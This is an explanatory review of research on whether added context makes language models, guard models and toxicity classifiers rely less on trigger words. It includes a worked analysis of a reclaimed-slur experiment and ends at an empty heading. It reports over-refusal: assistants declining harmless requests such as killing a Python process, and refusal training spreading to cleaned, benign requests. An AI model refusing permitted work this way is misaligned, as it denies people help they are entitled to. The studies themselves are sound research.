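# Does more context make language models rely less on keywords when they judge harm?

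## What it means to judge harm by keywords, and what counts as context

Companies that run websites and AI assistants use software to decide whether a text is harmful, such as a comment that may be abusive or a request that may be seeking help with a crime. The software outputs a harm judgment, which is either a label (safe or unsafe) or a score that rises with the apparent harm. The oldest method is a list of banned words. Language models process whole sentences, but researchers keep finding trigger words, which push a model's judgment towards "harmful" whatever the surrounding text means. An obvious remedy is to give the model more context, such as who is writing, in what situation, what an unusual term means or which rules apply. Researchers have tested in several ways whether this makes models rely less on trigger words.

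A rule that flags every text containing "kill" flags the question "how do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program written in the Python programming language. The same rule misses a request for a blog post that shames a teenager in public over a mistake and urges readers to join in, because the request contains no violent word or slur. In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) report finding this request in the training data of a safety model. Adding "shame" to the list of flagged words would catch the request, but it would also catch everyone who writes about being ashamed. A longer list would not help with the Python question either, because its harmful counterpart in *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), "kill a person", uses the same verb.

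Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found in *Which Words a Model Fears* that adding or replacing a single word still changes how often eight recent open models refuse.

### Four kinds of system

A toxicity classifier takes a comment and returns a score for how abusive it is. The best known is Perspective API, a service for publishers and platforms. Its last day will be December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

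Guard models are language models trained only to classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Tasawong and colleagues tested six: ShieldGemma, LlamaGuard-3, WildGuard, NemoGuard and two versions of Aegis. All have seven to nine billion parameters, small compared with the assistants they protect.

An LLM judge is a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, with a prompt that asks it to label a text. The labeling rules are in the prompt, so an operator can in principle change them without retraining the model. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges as the primary way to evaluate safety at scale.

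The harm-judging systems most people encounter are assistants that can refuse requests. They usually show no label or score, so an outsider sees only whether they answer or decline. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take audio input, gives the Python question as an example, which a model may refuse because it contains the word "kill".

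### Refusing and judging

A harm judgment is an estimate of how harmful a text is, while a refusal is an action, and either can change without the other. For example, a cautious assistant may decline a request that it would label harmless if asked.

Some evidence from inside the models suggests that judging a request harmful is separate from refusing it. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers. Researchers can look for a direction in which those numbers differ between harmful and harmless requests, shift the numbers along it and observe how the output changes. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and a different one for refusal. Shifting along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting along the refusal direction tended to produce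 refusals without reversing the harm judgment. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, weakened the refusal signal but left the internal estimate of harm in place. A summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong adds the reverse case, in which a model internally judges an instruction harmless but refuses it anyway.

These internal readings also call for caution. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal numbers, and *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that probes for harmful intent can be little more than keyword counters. It measures them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing. When the experimenters removed the vocabulary cues, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the probes ranked most pairs the wrong way round.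 Zhao and colleagues changed the internal numbers and observed the effect, which is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but it does not by itself rule out that a harmfulness direction partly tracks vocabulary.

The difference between refusing and judging matters in any experiment on context because added text can affect either. It might help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might only move the decision threshold, meaning how much apparent harm it takes for the model to flag or refuse a request. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that standing instructions such as "Avoid helping with unsafe requests" mostly shift the model's readiness to refuse and have less effect on how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A drop in refusals after someone adds context is therefore weak evidence, by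 itself, that the model understands the request better.

### Why single words come to predict the label

A guard model's reaction to the word "kill" comes from its training data, not from a hand-coded rule. The model learns from labeled texts, and training rewards any feature that helps predict the labels. If most of the texts containing "kill" are labeled "harmful", the word alone is a good predictor, and the model can reduce its errors without identifying who is killing what.

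*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such shortcuts, treats an attribute *a* (here, the presence of a word) as spuriously correlated with a label *y* when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y), meaning that the label is more or less likely when the word is present than it is overall. A trained model may rely on only some of the correlations in its data, so a correlation is reason to suspect a shortcut, but only testing the model can show whether it uses one.

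*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration of judging harm by keywords, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A classifier could give a harmless sentence like "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because words for identities were over-represented in the abusive comments in its training data.

Trigger words need not look dangerous. Tasawong and colleagues ranked the words in guard models' training data by local mutual information, which measures how strongly a word *w* goes with a label *y*:

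LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log[ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

The logarithm grows as the word makes the label more likely than usual, and the factor in front grows with the number of texts that have both the word and the label. A common word weakly associated with a label can therefore score higher than a rare word strongly associated with it. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 training texts are harmful. If a slur appears in 100 texts, 90 of them harmful, it scores 0.09 × log(0.9/0.4), or about 0.07. If "write" appears in 500 texts, 300 of them harmful, it scores 0.3 × log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.12. In WildGuard's training data, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Much of that data is synthetic, and its safe prompts tend to be questions, while its harmful ones tend to be orders beginning with "Write" or "Create". A model can label many such prompts correctly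 just by telling questions from orders.

Assistants learn similar associations when developers train them on harmful requests paired with refusals. The harmless parts of each request also become cues for refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. The phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but after training both predict a refusal.

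To measure the effect, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from the training requests and keep everything else. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving the documents legally. Before training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses requests, declined 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After training on the harmful examples alone, it declined all of them. When the training also included ordinary harmless requests, it declined 71% of the cleaned requests, and 45% of those that GPT-4o had reworded until only the general idea remained. The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method is crude, but its errors could hardly account for such a large increase.

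The 45% also suggests that refusal doesn't depend only on exact wording, since it carried over to requests that shared a topic but few phrases with the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this spread to how similarly the model processes two prompts during training. That similarity stayed high throughout between toxic prompts and prompts that merely look toxic, so teaching the model to refuse the toxic ones taught it to refuse the others too. The comparison used only 25 prompts of each type.

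A word's correlation with a label differs from its effect on the correct label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with a toy set of restaurant reviews. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so reviews that mention it are more likely to be positive than negative. "Pizza" then predicts a positive review, but changing it to "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review just as positive. If "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, neither word predicts the label, but changing "was" to "wasn't" in the same sentence makes the review negative. Because statistics on the data can't be used to distinguish these cases, someone has to change the word and know from the sentence's meaning whether the correct label should change too.

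### Four kinds of context

Context here means information that the model gets besides the text it is judging. Experiments have supplied four kinds, and they do different work.

One kind of context is information about the author or user. It can determine whether a message is harmful, since a slur may be contemptuous from an outsider but friendly from a member of the group it once targeted. For requests, this information may come as a user profile, which matters because advice that is safe for one person can be dangerous for another. Alloula and colleagues cite earlier work in which common guard models, given such a profile, missed a very large share of the unsafe cases.

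The situation is where and why the words are used, such as in a video game, a court report or a programmers' forum. It doesn't have to be written down. In *AOR-Bench*, a spoken request sounds harmful on its own, but background noise in the recording shows that the setting is legitimate.

An explanation of an unfamiliar term gives the model a meaning it may lack. Alloula and colleagues imagine people writing "alky" for alcohol to evade keyword filters, and a judge whose prompt defines the term. That definition doesn't change the rules for what counts as harmful. A policy sets those rules, so telling the judge that requests about alcohol are now unsafe is a change of policy.

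Alloula and colleagues split a judgment into two steps. The judge first works out what a prompt is about and how severe it is, then applies the policy to that reading. For example, a remark that women have historically faced discrimination belongs to the category "violence and hate" at low severity, and their standard policy counts it as safe. Under a stricter policy that bans every mention of the category, the same remark is unsafe, even though the judge reads it the same way. Definitions should affect the first step, and in their experiments adding one never changes the correct label. A new policy should affect the rule applied in the second step, and it often does change the correct label.

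Many prompts also include worked examples, which are a few texts with their correct labels. These are separate from the four kinds of context, but they often appear in the same prompt as a definition or a policy. Alloula and colleagues cite research in which models used examples as cues to the available labels and the expected format of the answer. If accuracy rises after an experimenter adds a definition and five examples together, the examples alone may have caused the improvement.

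### A notation for word reliance

Write f(w, r, c) for a model's harm score, where *w* is the trigger word, *r* is the rest of the text and *c* is the context, with c = ∅ when there is none. For an assistant, *f* can stand for the probability of a refusal. Now replace *w* with another word *w′* that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Word reliance is the size of the resulting change:

D(c) = | f(w, r, c) − f(w′, r, c) |

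The question is whether D(c) is smaller than D(∅) on average over many texts. The condition on *w′* matters because some word changes should change the score, such as replacing "kill a person" with "thank a person".

The score for a single text cannot show whether context makes a model rely less on a keyword. In an invented example, a model without context gives "how do I kill a Python process?" a score of 0.80 and the same question with "stop" a score of 0.30, a gap of 0.50. It flags anything above 0.60, so it wrongly flags the first question. If the operator adds that the user is a programmer and the scores fall to 0.35 and 0.25, the false alarm disappears and the gap shrinks to 0.10, so the context has weakened the model's reliance on "kill". If the scores instead fall to 0.55 and 0.05, the false alarm also disappears, but the gap is still 0.50. The model has become more lenient towards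 both questions and relies on the word as much as before. A summary figure like R², the share of the variation in scores that a regression attributes to which word a text contains, cannot replace the gap as a measure either.

### Counting errors

Most studies report errors against human labels, using four measures all calculated from one table of counts. In this example, a moderator runs 1,000 comments through a filter, and 100 of the comments are harmful.

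| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless (900) | 90 | 810 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 80 of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.59 here, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The equivalent measure for an assistant is its refusal rate on harmless requests.

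Precision depends on the share of texts that are harmful as well as on the filter. If this filter were run on 500 harmful and 500 harmless comments with the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would rise from 47% to 89%. So precision figures are hard to compare between test sets with different shares of harmful text.

Two models with similar F1 scores can also behave very differently. Across the six test sets that Tasawong and colleagues used, the guard model Aegis-Permissive averaged 79.8% recall and 70.7% precision, and Aegis-Defensive averaged 90.1% recall and 61.3% precision. Their F1 scores were close, at 73.6 and 71.8, but Aegis-Defensive caught more of the harmful prompts and a larger share of its flags were false alarms.

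## How often context changes people's judgments of harm

Precision, recall and F1 treat the human labels as correct, so they depend on what the labelers could see. A model should change its judgment of a comment after reading the conversation around it when people do, and only then. How often people change their judgment is therefore a standard for models. A model can match that rate and still be wrong, if it changes its judgment on different comments than people do.

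### Comments with and without the one they answer

In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues measured how often context changed people's judgments of 250 randomly chosen comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group of crowd workers saw each comment alone. A separate group also saw the discussion's title and the comment being answered. Three people in each group rated each comment, and the team averaged each group's scores and rounded them to "toxic" or "not toxic". Toxic meant rude or disrespectful enough that the comment might make people leave the discussion.

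| | Toxic with context | Not toxic with context |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic without context | 7 | 4 |
| Not toxic without context | 9 | 230 |

Context changed 13 labels, or 5.2%. One of the four comments no longer labeled toxic contained the words "Burn a gay?", and the parent comment showed that the writers were discussing a flame on a gay pride emblem. The share of comments labeled toxic rose from 4.4% to 6.4%, a statistically significant increase.

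The 5.2% figure is low mainly because most comments are harmless with or without context. Of the 20 comments that at least one group called toxic, 13 changed label. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with context, because different people rated the comments in each condition and one rater out of three can change a label. The experiment had no second group working without context to show how often that happens.

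The team then collected labels for 20,000 more comments, showing labelers the context for half of them, and trained classifiers with and without access to the parent comment. They tested all the classifiers against labels from people who had seen the context. Access to the parent comment didn't consistently improve performance. Perspective API's AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 when the team added the parent's text to its input, but the difference was not statistically significant. BERT, an older Google language model that researchers often adapt for classification, did slightly worse with the parent comment when its training labels came from people who hadn't seen the context, and slightly better when they came from people who had.

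Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that context-sensitive comments were too rare for the classifiers to learn from, and too rare to affect the test results. The first claim is convincing, since only 1.5% of the comments labeled in context were toxic, and a training set of 6,000 therefore contained about 90 toxic examples. The second is weaker, because AUROC compares toxic comments with harmless ones, so each toxic comment has a large effect on the score even when there are few of them. In the smaller sample, 9 of the 16 comments that were toxic in context had not seemed toxic without it.

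### Measuring how sensitive a post is

A yes-or-no label hides smaller changes of opinion. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues therefore compared the shares of raters who called a post toxic. For a post *p*, let s_oc(p) be that share among raters who saw the post out of context, and s_ic(p) the share among raters who saw it in context, together with its parent. The post's context sensitivity is the difference:

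δ(p) = s_oc(p) − s_ic(p)

A positive δ means that the post seems less toxic in context. For example, one reply in the data asked whether a gas station attendant should be able to refuse to serve a gay man. Of the raters who saw it alone, 60% called it toxic. None did after reading the parent post, which argued that baking a cake is an art and selling gasoline is not, so δ was 0.6.

The team took 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, a public collection in which ten people had rated each post without seeing its parent, the post it replied to. Five new people then rated each post with its parent. The share of raters who called a post toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of posts, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. When the team converted the shares to yes-or-no labels, 5.3% changed, almost exactly the Wikipedia rate. But context mostly made these posts seem less toxic, whereas on Wikipedia it mostly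 made comments seem more toxic. Xenos and colleagues call the two results consistent, but the earlier counts contradict this.

Large values of δ were rare. Small values are hard to interpret because, with five raters in context, one person's opinion moves s_ic by 0.2, and because the two sets of ratings came from different people.

To test whether context helps a model, the team gave Perspective API each post with and without its parent and measured the average error, meaning the distance between Perspective's score and s_ic. Adding the parent clearly reduced the error only for posts where δ was at least 0.2 in either direction. The benefit did not show over all 10,000 posts because posts with a δ of zero dominated the average. Perspective's error also grew with δ whether or not it had the parent. Xenos and colleagues attribute this to its training labels, which came from people who had seen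 no context.

Context-sensitive posts are rare, but a model can help find them. The team trained a model to predict δ from a post's text and used it to pick 250 posts from the two million in the full collection. Under a threshold that allowed for disagreement among raters, 39.6% of these posts were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of 250 posts picked at random.

### How much context can improve a score

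Suppose that a share *s* of the test items depends on context, and that a model without context already gets a fraction *a* of those items right. Perfect use of context then raises accuracy by

gain = s × (1 − a)

If 5% of comments depend on context, adding context can raise a model's accuracy by at most five percentage points, and only if the model had been getting all of those comments wrong. If it had been getting half of them right by luck, the most it can gain is 2.5 points, or 25 comments in a test of 1,000. Ordinary variation between training runs could hide a gain of that size. Finding no improvement in accuracy on randomly chosen comments is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use context.

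Context can change F1 much more than accuracy. We can score the Wikipedia raters who saw no context as if they were a model, using the labels made in context as the correct answers. They are right on 237 of 250 comments, an accuracy of 94.8%. But only 7 of their 11 flags are correct, and they find 7 of the 16 toxic comments, so their F1 is 0.52. Perfect use of context would raise accuracy by 5.2 percentage points and F1 from 0.52 to 1.

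### Where context matters more often

The 5% rate comes from randomly chosen comments. For *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), Yu, Blanco and Hong instead collected Reddit comments that contained words from a list of hate words, along with the comments before and after them. When raters saw the parent comment, 38.3% of the labels changed. (The paper's abstract says "most comments", which overstates this.) Raters also used different labels from those in the other experiments, choosing between hate, neutral and counter speech (a reply that opposes someone else's hate). Counter speech is often hard to recognize without seeing the comment it answers. Although context changed many of the raters' labels, giving a classifier the parent comment raised its F1 by only 0.02 or 0.03.

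Tweets fall in between. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets after reading the preceding ones. About three months later, the same pool of workers labeled the tweets without that context. Workers called 10% of the tweets abusive with context and 18% without it.

People who saw tweets without context were especially likely to label those with swear words "abusive". Menini and colleagues measured this association with a coefficient that is 0 when there is no association and 1 when it is perfect. The coefficient was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. Part of the drop occurred because the number of abusive labels fell by almost half while the number of tweets with swear words stayed the same. But people who see only the tweet still appear to judge it partly by its swear words, and a model trained on their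 labels will learn to do the same.

Not all of these changes were due to context. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) re-examined the 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed. One author sorted the changes by cause and judged that context had been necessary in 55% of cases. In another 31%, the raters had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, and in 14% the tweet was so unclear that either label was arbitrary. If this author's judgments are right, about 7% of all the tweets depended on context, close to the rates for Wikipedia and Civil Comments.

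The higher Reddit rate may be more relevant than the 5% to the question of whether models rely on keywords, because the comments that a keyword-driven model misjudges are those that contain a likely trigger word.

### Telling people who is speaking

Information about the author can change labels too. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues asked crowd workers about 1,351 tweets, some of them in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans. One group saw only the tweets. The team told a second group which dialect each tweet was probably in, and asked a third to consider the author's likely race. For the tweets in African American English, workers in the first group said that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers, compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third. Only the information about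 race significantly changed how often workers said that these tweets offended them personally, lowering the share from 26.9% to 18.0%. These are shares of individual answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the 5% of majority labels that changed on Wikipedia.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) takes this result as evidence that part of the problem is how people label tweets, not the tweets themselves. This is plausible because someone who doesn't know a dialect may mistake its ordinary expressions for insults. But Sap and colleagues point out that three quarters of the workers were white and that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced their answers. If so, the workers became more lenient without understanding the tweets any better. The experiment had no independent standard for telling the two explanations apart. A survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech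 Detection* (2022), also warns that information about an author can strengthen raters' biases instead of suppressing them.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and other colleagues later found no significant difference between Black and white raters in how offensive they found tweets in African American English. In a second experiment, conservative raters found such tweets more offensive than other raters did. Recruiting raters from the tweet author's group may therefore not have the same effect as telling raters about the author.

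Informed people also disagree, which makes the standard for models less definite. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues collected ratings of posts about eight groups, both from members of the group discussed and from outsiders. The two disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders tended to see more harm than members did in posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and less in posts about Asian people. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that this division is too coarse because members of the same group also disagree, including about reclaimed slurs.

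### When the labelers never saw the context

In seven of the ten public datasets that Pavlopoulos and colleagues surveyed, the labelers saw each text without context. Scoring a model against such labels penalizes it for using context correctly. A model that judged the 250 Wikipedia comments exactly as the raters with context did would get an F1 of 0.52 against the labels made without context, because nine of its 16 flags would count as false alarms and it would appear to miss four toxic comments. A model that ignored the context and reproduced the labels made without it would get an F1 of 1.

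Menini and colleagues trained BERT on single tweets labeled without context, and it reached an F1 of 0.89, averaged over the abusive and harmless classes. When they added the preceding tweets to the input and used labels made in context, it reached about 0.76. The gap remained when they gave both versions the same number of abusive tweets. They suggest that the first task is easier because the words that determine the label are in the tweet itself. But both the input and the correct answers had changed, so the drop doesn't show that reading the context made BERT worse.

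Labels made without context can't explain every failure. In *ModelCitizens*, GPT-4o wrote conversations around the posts, and raters judged the posts within them. Measured against group members' labels, GPT-4o was 67.9% accurate on the whole test set and 64.2% accurate on the posts with conversations. The eight other off-the-shelf models that the team tested on those posts also did worse on them than on the whole test set. However, the conversations were artificial, and the team asked GPT-4o for both a harmful and a harmless conversation for each post, so context may matter more often in this collection than on a real website.

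### Whether harm belongs to the text or to the event

All these comparisons need correct answers, and researchers disagree about what makes an answer correct. One view is that a text has a fixed label and context is extra evidence about what that label is. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017) gives the example of a reader's comment, "Just remember no trabjo no cervesa" (roughly, "no work, no beer"). The comment contains no slur, but it appeared under a news story about work requirements for food stamps, where it implied that Latino immigrants abuse the program. On this view, the comment was already hateful, and the headline only helps a reader or a model to recognize that. A fixed label gives every model the same correct answers and suits moderators, who often have to act before they know how readers will react.

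In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2026), Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi argue that context is part of what makes a message harmful. A slur can be an insult, a sign of solidarity or a quotation in an appeal to a moderator, so they think no single label can be right for the words alone. They write the usual approach as y = f(x), where *x* is the text and *y* the label. For classifiers that also take the context *C* into account they write y = f(x, C), and they object that adding *C* improves the prediction without changing what the model predicts. They propose to judge an event instead, consisting of the text, the context and an audience *a*. Its toxicity depends on two quantities between 0 and 1:

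τ = g(ν, σ)

Here ν is how strongly the audience feels that the message violates a norm, and σ is how much stress it causes them. The function *g* can be their product or any other rule that gives zero whenever either quantity is zero. For example, an obscene insult in Chinese is not toxic for a recipient who can't read Chinese, however hostile the sender was, but it could be highly toxic for someone who can.

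This definition makes toxicity depend heavily on the audience. If a reader considers any mention of a gay couple indecent and finds it distressing, a harmless remark about one violates a norm and causes stress, so it counts as toxic for that reader. Berezin and colleagues would require developers to state whose reactions they are measuring, and would let them give more weight to the people a message targets. They also separate measuring toxicity from deciding whether to remove a message. Developers would still have to choose an audience, but their choice would be visible. Stress is also hard to measure outside a laboratory, and harder to trace to one message.

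The disagreement affects how to test whether a model relies on keywords, because a word swap is informative only if the correct answer stays the same. Replacing "kill" with "stop" in the question about a Python process keeps the answer the same on either view. But if harm belongs to the event, replacing a slur with a neutral name for the same group may remove an insult when the author is an outsider and change little when the author is a member. The experimenter then has to decide the correct answer separately for each author and audience.

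## The reclaimed-slur experiment

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) used reclaimed slurs to test how much models rely on individual words in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They used one set of correct answers for writers who belong to the group a slur names and another for writers who don't. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) report that moderation tools largely fail to tell reclaimed slurs from hateful ones.

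As Dorn and colleagues gave three language models more context, the choice of slur explained less of the models' harm scores. They took this as a sign that context helps a model understand how a slur is being used, but the paper's accuracy results fit that conclusion poorly.

### Posts that differ in one word

The team started from three million tweets by about 3,000 Twitter users whose profiles listed non-binary pronouns. It picked tweets that seemed to use a slur without contempt but that Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, scored as highly toxic. Replacing the slur in each tweet with a blank gave 109 templates. In one, the writer wishes for another coworker who is a [blank]. The team then filled each template with each of eight slurs for LGBTQ+ people to make QueerReclaimLex, a collection of 872 possible posts.

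The eight versions of a template differ only in the slur, so a difference between their scores comes from the slur. Some posts sound artificial, however, because a slur for one group may not suit a sentence written about another. The team also had to leave out most slurs aimed at non-binary people because the words didn't fit the templates' grammar.

Choosing tweets that Detoxify scored as toxic makes errors more common than they would be in ordinary posts, so the results can't show how often moderation systems misjudge queer users in general. This affects comparisons between prompts less, because every prompt was tested on the same posts.

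The tweets selected for the experiment all had high toxicity scores, and little in their text was changed except the slur. Yet Detoxify missed 53% of the resulting posts that annotators considered harmful if written by an outsider. Unless the team used a higher cutoff for the test than for choosing the tweets, the new slurs must have lowered many of the scores.

### Two labels for each post

Six transgender and non-binary annotators, recruited through the organization Queer in AI, labeled the posts. Two of them rated each post harmful, harmless or uncertain, once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur names and once assuming that the author did not. They labeled 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% when they assumed an out-group author.

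Part of this gap follows from the definition of harm that the annotators received. Nine of its eleven criteria apply only to out-group authors. These include using a slur pejoratively, attacking a minority and spreading negative stereotypes. The other two apply to all authors and cover causing someone reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system such as sexism.

The annotators still had to use their own judgment. They were more likely to call an in-group post harmful when the author applied the slur to other people, although no criterion mentions this. They never called one harmful when the author was recalling a time someone had used the slur. They were also more lenient with out-group authors who quoted a slur, discussed it or objected to someone else's use of it.

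Annotators agreed on 83% of the posts when they assumed an in-group author and on 69.5% when they assumed an out-group author. The team removed 88 cases in which one annotator answered "harmful" and the other "harmless", so the remaining posts are clearer than the full collection. The team then tested the models on 752 posts with in-group labels and 641 with out-group labels.

The labels also come from only six annotators, four of whom answered a survey about themselves. All four identified with the same slur, but only two identified with a second, two with a third, and one with a fourth. Many labels probably came from people the slur doesn't describe.

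### Three prompts

The team tested GPT-3.5, a version of LLaMA 2 with 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. Each model had to give every post a harm score between 0 and 1, under three prompts:

- The plain prompt contained the task, the annotators' definition of harm, an explanation of "in-group" and "out-group", and the post.
- The author prompt added a sentence on the author's membership, such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post."
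- The examples prompt also added four worked examples, each with an author, a tweet, a score and the reasoning behind the score.

In one of the worked examples, a trans author describes a customer who refused to pay for her coffee because a trans person had served her, and quotes the slur the customer used. The example's score is 0 because a trans person does no harm by talking about a time when someone called them a slur. Researchers call this technique chain-of-thought prompting because the examples show the model how to reason towards an answer.

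Detoxify and Perspective API served as baselines. They take only the text of a post, so the team could not give them any information about the author.

The plain prompt already includes a policy as context, but it omits the fact that most of the policy depends on, so a model can't determine from the prompt whether the nine out-group criteria apply.

The team didn't test a prompt that included the worked examples but left out the author's group membership, so the examples alone may explain an improvement under the third prompt.

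### How much the slur explains

To measure how far the scores depended on the slur, Dorn and colleagues fitted a linear regression whose only predictors were which slur a post contained:

y(x) = β₀ + Σ βⱼ sⱼ(x) + ε

Here y(x) is the model's harm score for post *x*, and sⱼ(x) is 1 if the post contains slur *j* and 0 otherwise. The team left one slur out of the sum as a reference, so β₀ is the average score of posts with that slur, and βⱼ is how much higher or lower the average is for slur *j*. The remainder, ε, is whatever the slur doesn't explain. The regression's best prediction for any post is the average score of all posts with the same slur, so R² has a simple form:

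R² = (variance of the predicted scores) / (variance of all scores)

With the plain prompt, R² was at least 0.19 for all three language models. R² fell when the prompt included the author's membership, and fell again when the prompt included the worked examples. For the human labels, R² was at most 0.05.

The square root of R² gives the standard deviation of the slur averages as a share of the standard deviation of all the scores, which is 44% at an R² of 0.19 and 22% at 0.05. The human R² is the right standard because a model that agreed perfectly with the annotators would match it. It need not be zero, since the annotators may reasonably have considered some slurs worse than others. With the plain prompt, all three models had an R² well above the human figure. They also gave their highest average scores to the same three slurs, which suggests that they had learned a similar ranking.

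The paper mentions 15 combinations of model and prompt in this analysis, but three language models and three prompts make nine. The other two systems, Detoxify and Perspective API, take no prompt, so they don't explain the difference. The team probably counted the in-group and out-group versions of the author and examples prompts separately. With the plain prompt, that makes five versions for each of the three language models.

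### Which models became more accurate

If context had helped the models understand the posts better, their judgments should also have moved closer to the human labels. The table gives the F1 scores.

| | In-group, plain | In-group, author | In-group, examples | Out-group, plain | Out-group, author | Out-group, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
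| LLaMA 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Detoxify | 0.25 | – | – | 0.59 | – | – |
| Perspective API | 0.33 | – | – | 0.41 | – | – |

For in-group authors, telling the model that the author belonged to the group helped only GPT-3.5. The worked examples helped GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 but made Mistral worse. Precision never exceeded 0.40 for these authors, so at least six in ten flags were wrong under every prompt.

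The F1 scores for in-group and out-group authors aren't comparable. A filter that flagged every post would get an F1 of about 0.27 on the in-group posts, of which 15.5% are harmful, and 0.90 on the out-group posts, of which 82.4% are. Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models seem to treat all authors as outsiders, because the out-group scores are higher and the models raise many false alarms on in-group posts. But any filter that flags a lot of posts would show the same pattern, and no model reached 0.90 on the out-group posts. With the plain prompt, the language models missed between 36% and 68% of the posts that were harmful when written by an outsider.

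F1 also hides what changed within each group. With precision *P* and recall *R*, a model raises 100 × R × (1 − P) / P false alarms for every 100 harmful posts in the set. For in-group authors, the published figures give these approximate results:

| For every 100 harmful posts | Plain | Author | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 caught, 440 false alarms | 92 caught, 290 false alarms | 90 caught, 200 false alarms |
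| LLaMA 2 | 90 caught, 380 false alarms | 92 caught, 420 false alarms | 78 caught, 120 false alarms |
| Mistral | 65 caught, 210 false alarms | 42 caught, 90 false alarms | 28 caught, 60 false alarms |

With the full context, GPT-3.5 raised fewer than half as many false alarms and still caught nearly all the harmful posts. LLaMA 2 did not improve when told only that the author belonged to the group. The worked examples removed about 70% of its false alarms, but it also missed moderately more harmful posts. Mistral lost more than half of its correct flags along with the false ones, so it mostly flagged fewer posts overall. Some of GPT-3.5's improvement may also come from a higher decision threshold, rather than from getting better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. Separating the two effects would take a measure such as AUROC, because one precision and one recall figure per prompt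 aren't enough.

For posts by out-group authors, precision stayed between 0.79 and 0.87 under every prompt. About 82% of those posts were harmful, so flagging posts at random would have given a precision of about 0.82. F1 rose and fell with the number of posts the models flagged.

Comparing results for in-group and out-group authors shows whether a model used the information in the author prompt. GPT-3.5 flagged fewer in-group posts and more out-group posts than under the plain prompt, in line with the labels. LLaMA 2 flagged many more out-group posts but no fewer in-group ones. Mistral flagged fewer of both, which looks more like general leniency than a response to who was writing.

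Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) later tested the Detoxify baseline on 790 sentences, half of them harmful, from *SLAyiNG*, a dataset of real sentences with queer slang. Its F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.25 and 0.59 in the earlier experiment. They see this as confirmation that reclaimed slurs are especially likely to mislead such classifiers.

The comparison must account for the share of harmful texts. If only 15.5% of the *SLAyiNG* sentences had been harmful and Detoxify's error rates had stayed the same, its F1 would have been about 0.48. That is still well above 0.25, but Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify already scored as toxic, which lowers its result on in-group posts for a reason unrelated to slurs in general.

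### Posts that reveal their author's group

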